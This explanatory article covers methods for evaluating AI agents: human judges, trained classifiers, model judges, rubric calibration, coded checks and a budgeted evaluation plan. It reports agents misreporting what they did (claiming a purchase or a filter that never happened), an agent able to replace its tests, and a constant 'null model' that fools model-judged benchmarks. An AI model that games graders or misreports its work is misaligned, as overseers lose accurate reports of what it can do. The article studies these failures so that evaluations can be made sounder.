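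People picked the human over an agent 84 per cent of the time in one study and 77 per cent in another. The best classifiers correctly labelled 85 per cent of the test recordings as human or agent, using only the character's coordinates and not the video. But when a pair showed two different agents, all six classifiers were poor at predicting which one people would find more human-like. A developer choosing between two versions of her agent needs that prediction, so a classifier that reliably separates agents from people may still be of little use to her.

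A classifier can also pick up clues that have nothing to do with the task. The human players had to stop each recording by hand, so their characters stood still for a moment at the end. Devlin and colleagues cut off the last one to three seconds. Without the cut, a classifier might have learned that a pause means a human, and an agent could have raised its score by standing still. They recommend against using their classifiers to reward agents, because agents can exploit a scorer that never changes.

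Their results also give reason to be cautious about stored verdicts. In the first study, 78 per cent of people on average found one agent more human-like than the other, but only 62 per cent did in the second, although the researchers had matched the videos. In the remaining pairs, human players appeared with one of the agents in the first study and with the other in the second. The researchers suggest that those pairs might have influenced the verdicts. If so, a new judge who watches a different set of videos may not agree with a stored verdict.

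### Keeping people but saving their time

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) kept human judges but reused the situations in which they judged agents. The agents worked in the Playhouse, a simulated house where one player gives instructions, such as to take a ball from a shelf, and the other carries them out. In a live evaluation, people gave the instructions and judged the agent as they played. Each agent needed about 2,200 five-minute sessions, or about 180 hours. People also tended to give weaker agents easier instructions, which made the scores harder to interpret.

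The team's Standardised Test Suite starts from recordings of two people playing together. A program replays a recording up to a chosen point, usually around when the instruction is given, and then lets the agent take over. A person later watches a video of the agent's attempt and marks it as a success or failure. The first version had 160 scenarios, and each agent attempted each one ten times. Judging an agent this way took less than a sixth of the human time that a live evaluation did.

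The team checked the shortcut by measuring how closely each method's ranking of agents matched the live ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The test suite scored 0.81, scripted tasks with coded rewards scored 0.64, and a measure of how well each agent predicted human players' actions scored 0.46.

Because judging was cheaper, the team evaluated 5.5 times as many agents a month as before, with a quarter fewer raters. It evaluated more than 500 agents in all, while scores on the suite rose by 24 per cent. Some of that gain may be specific to the 160 fixed scenarios, and the team planned to add new ones in batches.

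A follow-up, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), used the suite to compare training methods. Agents trained on the coded rewards of six scripted tasks did poorly when people judged them, presumably because they could not handle the variety of human requests. Agents that first copied human players and then learned from human feedback did significantly better than agents that only copied, even some that were more than twice their size. So training on human feedback can produce improvements that people confirm in a separate test.

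### General models as judges

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge the agent, without collecting any verdicts first. She gives the model the task, a record of what the agent did, and a rubric that lists the criteria and describes each grade. The drawback, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), is that the evaluation inherits the judging model's biases and failure modes.

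*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed how serious those failures can be. The researchers built a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every request, and submitted it to three popular chatbot tests with model judges. A person would probably have rejected the answer at the first request, but the null model had a win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. It did so even though benchmark designers had already introduced corrections for length and style to make such tests harder to game.

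This was a deliberate attack, meant mostly as a proof of concept, and it doesn't show how today's judges would respond to the same answer. An organiser can test for this weakness by submitting a constant answer to the benchmark, much as BASALT uses a random agent to check human judges. But the researchers warn that a cheat could use a language model to write less obvious answers. To find out whether a judge accepts those, the organiser has to compare its verdicts with people's.

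*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 attempts at web-browsing tasks by agents built on four language models. Six experts reviewed the attempts, and where two of them judged the same attempt, they agreed on success 89.3 per cent of the time. The paper compares the experts' verdicts with those of 12 model judges and of the benchmarks' own coded rules.

The rules approved only 55.9 per cent of the attempts that experts considered successful. For example, one rule accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it failed an agent that gave the name in a full sentence. The model judges usually made the opposite mistake, approving failed attempts. The most precise one approved 83.1 per cent of the successes, but 30 per cent of the attempts it approved were failures, compared with 16 per cent for the rules.

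The table gives the success rates that each method produced on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of ordinary websites.

| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Coded rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The model judge changed the ranking because it did not overrate every agent equally. It overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 percentage points and the other agents by 5 to 9, which put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, although the experts had ranked GPT-4o higher. The coded rules also reversed these two agents. Both reversals are small, because each agent was scored on about 78 tasks and the gaps amount to two or three tasks.

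Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's account of what it had done. One agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal, but it only put the cereal in the cart and told the customer it had found the right product. The judge recorded a purchase. Another agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. People make this mistake too, as the participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study did with her pizza order.

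The judges were even less reliable at detecting harmful side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged an attempt for possible side effects, the experts agreed only about 7 per cent of the time. Detecting unrequested behaviour is one of the main reasons to use human judges.

A simple calculation shows how a developer could exploit such a judge. Suppose her agent completes 40 per cent of its tasks, and the judge approves 83 per cent of the successes and 24 per cent of the failures. These rates roughly match the most precise judge in the study. The agent's score is then

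0.83 × 40 + 0.24 × 60 ≈ 48 per cent.

Suppose she keeps choosing versions that score higher, and these happen to describe their failures more persuasively. If the judge then approves 48 per cent of failures, double the earlier rate, the score rises to 62 per cent even though the agent completes no more tasks.

The models in *AgentRewardBench* are well over a year old, and newer judges probably make fewer mistakes. Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always help, though. Lù and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini was slightly less precise with both a screenshot and a text description of the page than with the screenshot alone. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests judges that can inspect the live environment, two newer models judged spreadsheet tasks best with both kinds of evidence, but did best on word-processing tasks with screenshots alone.

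### Calibrating a judge on human grades

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model judge grade more like people. They rebuilt 129 requests that real users had made to coding agents. Their judge examines the agent's code, uses evidence from running the finished program, and grades 11 qualities from 0 to 2. To calibrate it, the researchers had two people independently grade 56 pieces of work. A third person then reviewed the work and the graders' reasons to set reference grades. When the judge used the same rubric as the people, it did not match the reference grades well enough, so the researchers rewrote its instructions over several rounds, checking each version against the same grades.

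The judge ended up agreeing with the reference 93.0 per cent of the time on whether a grade should be zero or higher, compared with 92.9 per cent for the two people. This sounds like human-level judgement, but a high figure can require very little skill. Suppose 93 per cent of the reference grades are above zero. A judge that never gives a zero would agree with 93 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

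κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

For the judge that never gives a zero, both quantities are 0.93, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1.

Shi and colleagues compared exact grades and found an average κ of 0.341 between the two people but only 0.144 between the judge and a person. The people agreed most on whether the program ran properly, with a κ of 0.622, compared with only 0.283 between the judge and a person. The judge's agreement with people may be even lower on new work, because the researchers seem to have measured it on the same work they had used to revise the judge's instructions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement needs to improve and still want people to review subtle cases.

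They also turned the judge's criticisms into instructions and asked the coding agents to revise their work. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points, and agents that got a second attempt without the criticisms improved less. Some repairs were clearly real. One agent replaced a placeholder user interface with working forms and navigation. But the same rubric shaped both the advice and the second score, so the average gain doesn't show how much more people would have liked the revised work.

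### Scoring without judges

Agents' Last Exam, by Sun and colleagues, uses no human judges. Wherever possible, code compares the agent's output with a reference supplied by an expert. If an exact match is impossible, the rubric has to depend on something measurable in the output. Experts do their work before grading. More than 250 of them helped build the benchmark, and a committee checks each task's reference and makes sure that the scoring limits are neither impossibly narrow nor too lenient.

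The agent can write only to an output folder and cannot see the reference files. This should prevent tricks like the one in SWE-Lancer, where an agent could replace the tests. Keeping most of the tasks private limits overfitting to the fixed scorer.

The results from web agents give some support to this preference for code. The coded rules approved far fewer failures than the model judges did, though they also rejected nearly half of the successes. Careful experts can reduce such errors, but they cannot write a reference file for a task like making a beautiful waterfall. For such tasks, cheap scorers are most useful during development, with people making the final judgement.

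### An evaluation plan for a fixed budget

Suppose an organiser has $20,000 to find out whether a developer's new waterfall agent is better than her old one. Crowd workers cost $4.87 per comparison and 31 per cent of comparisons are draws, as in BASALT's 2022 waterfall task. A five-minute run of an agent costs 12.5 cents in computer time. The organiser could proceed as follows:

1. Use code during development. The developer tries 200 versions in 50 practice landscapes each, and a program checks for a waterfall and a picture. A model judge can help too. This saves the human judges for later, but it favours versions that game the checks. Luck also matters: if every version truly passed half the time, the best would appear to pass about 69 per cent of the time. Nobody should report that score as the result.

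2. Save human judges for the end. The developer then can't tune her agent to their tastes, although she also loses feedback that might have helped her. If the organiser spent the whole budget on judging all 200 versions, each would get about 14 decisive comparisons. The luckiest of 200 versions no better than the old one would then appear to beat it about 85 per cent of the time.

3. Declare a limit on submissions. The developer agrees in advance to submit four versions, which limits how much she can gain by picking the luckiest. If all four were only as good as the old version, the best would still appear to win about 53 per cent of the time. The cost is that she may leave her best version behind.

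4. Keep the test landscapes and tasks secret. This limits overfitting to particular landscapes, but the organiser has to replace them once developers have seen them. To detect a skill that works for only one task, she also needs secret tasks of other kinds, each with its own judging budget.

5. Hire new raters for each round. This limits overfitting to one panel's random errors, but the organiser has to recruit and test more people.

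6. Evaluate the winner again. New raters compare it with the old version in new landscapes, and only this second result counts. This removes the luck involved in choosing the winner, at the cost of another full round of judging.

7. Use a second rater pool. Experienced Minecraft builders watch some of the same videos, which can reveal that the winner depends on the crowd workers' tastes. Experts cost more, say $10 per comparison.

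8. Publish every version tested. The organiser reports the results of all four finalists and says how many versions the developer tried before them. Publication doesn't remove any overfitting, but it lets readers estimate how much of the best score could be luck. It costs the developer some privacy, which may be why Arena did not adopt a similar proposal.

If several developers need a shared leaderboard before the final round, the organiser can use a method such as the Ladder to reveal only clear improvements. The limit on submissions should apply to each organisation, not each account.

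### What the plan buys

The organiser divides the money like this:

| Stage | Comparisons | Running the agents | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 versions checked by code | 0 | $1,250 | $0 |
| Four finalists against the old version | 1,440 | $225 | $7,010 |
| Winner against the old version, repeated | 1,130 | $280 | $5,500 |
| Second rater pool, same videos | 400 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Total | 2,970 | $1,755 | $16,510 |

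This leaves about $1,700, enough for roughly 350 extra comparisons in which one video contains a planted fault. She can use these to estimate how often the judges miss such faults. At BASALT's pace, all the judging takes about 300 hours.

Suppose the four finalists beat the old version in 51, 54, 57 and 62 per cent of decisive comparisons. In the repeat evaluation, the winner's rate falls from 62 to 57 per cent. With about 780 decisive comparisons now, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 53 to 61 per cent, so the organiser can be fairly confident that crowd workers prefer the new version.

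The experienced builders prefer the new version in 53 per cent of their decisive comparisons, with an interval of about 47 to 59 per cent. This doesn't establish that they like the new version better, or that their tastes differ from the crowd workers'. A second pool of this size can reveal only a large difference in taste, such as if the builders preferred the new version in only 45 per cent of decisive comparisons. The organiser should therefore publish the two results separately and claim an improvement only for the crowd workers.

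An organiser with $6,000 for judging could skip the first human round. The developer would use code to choose a single finalist, and crowd workers would compare it with the old version 1,130 times. The developer would not use their verdicts to choose the finalist, so selection could not inflate the result. But if the code had picked a version that only exploited flaws in the checks, the workers would reject it and there would be no other finalist to use instead.
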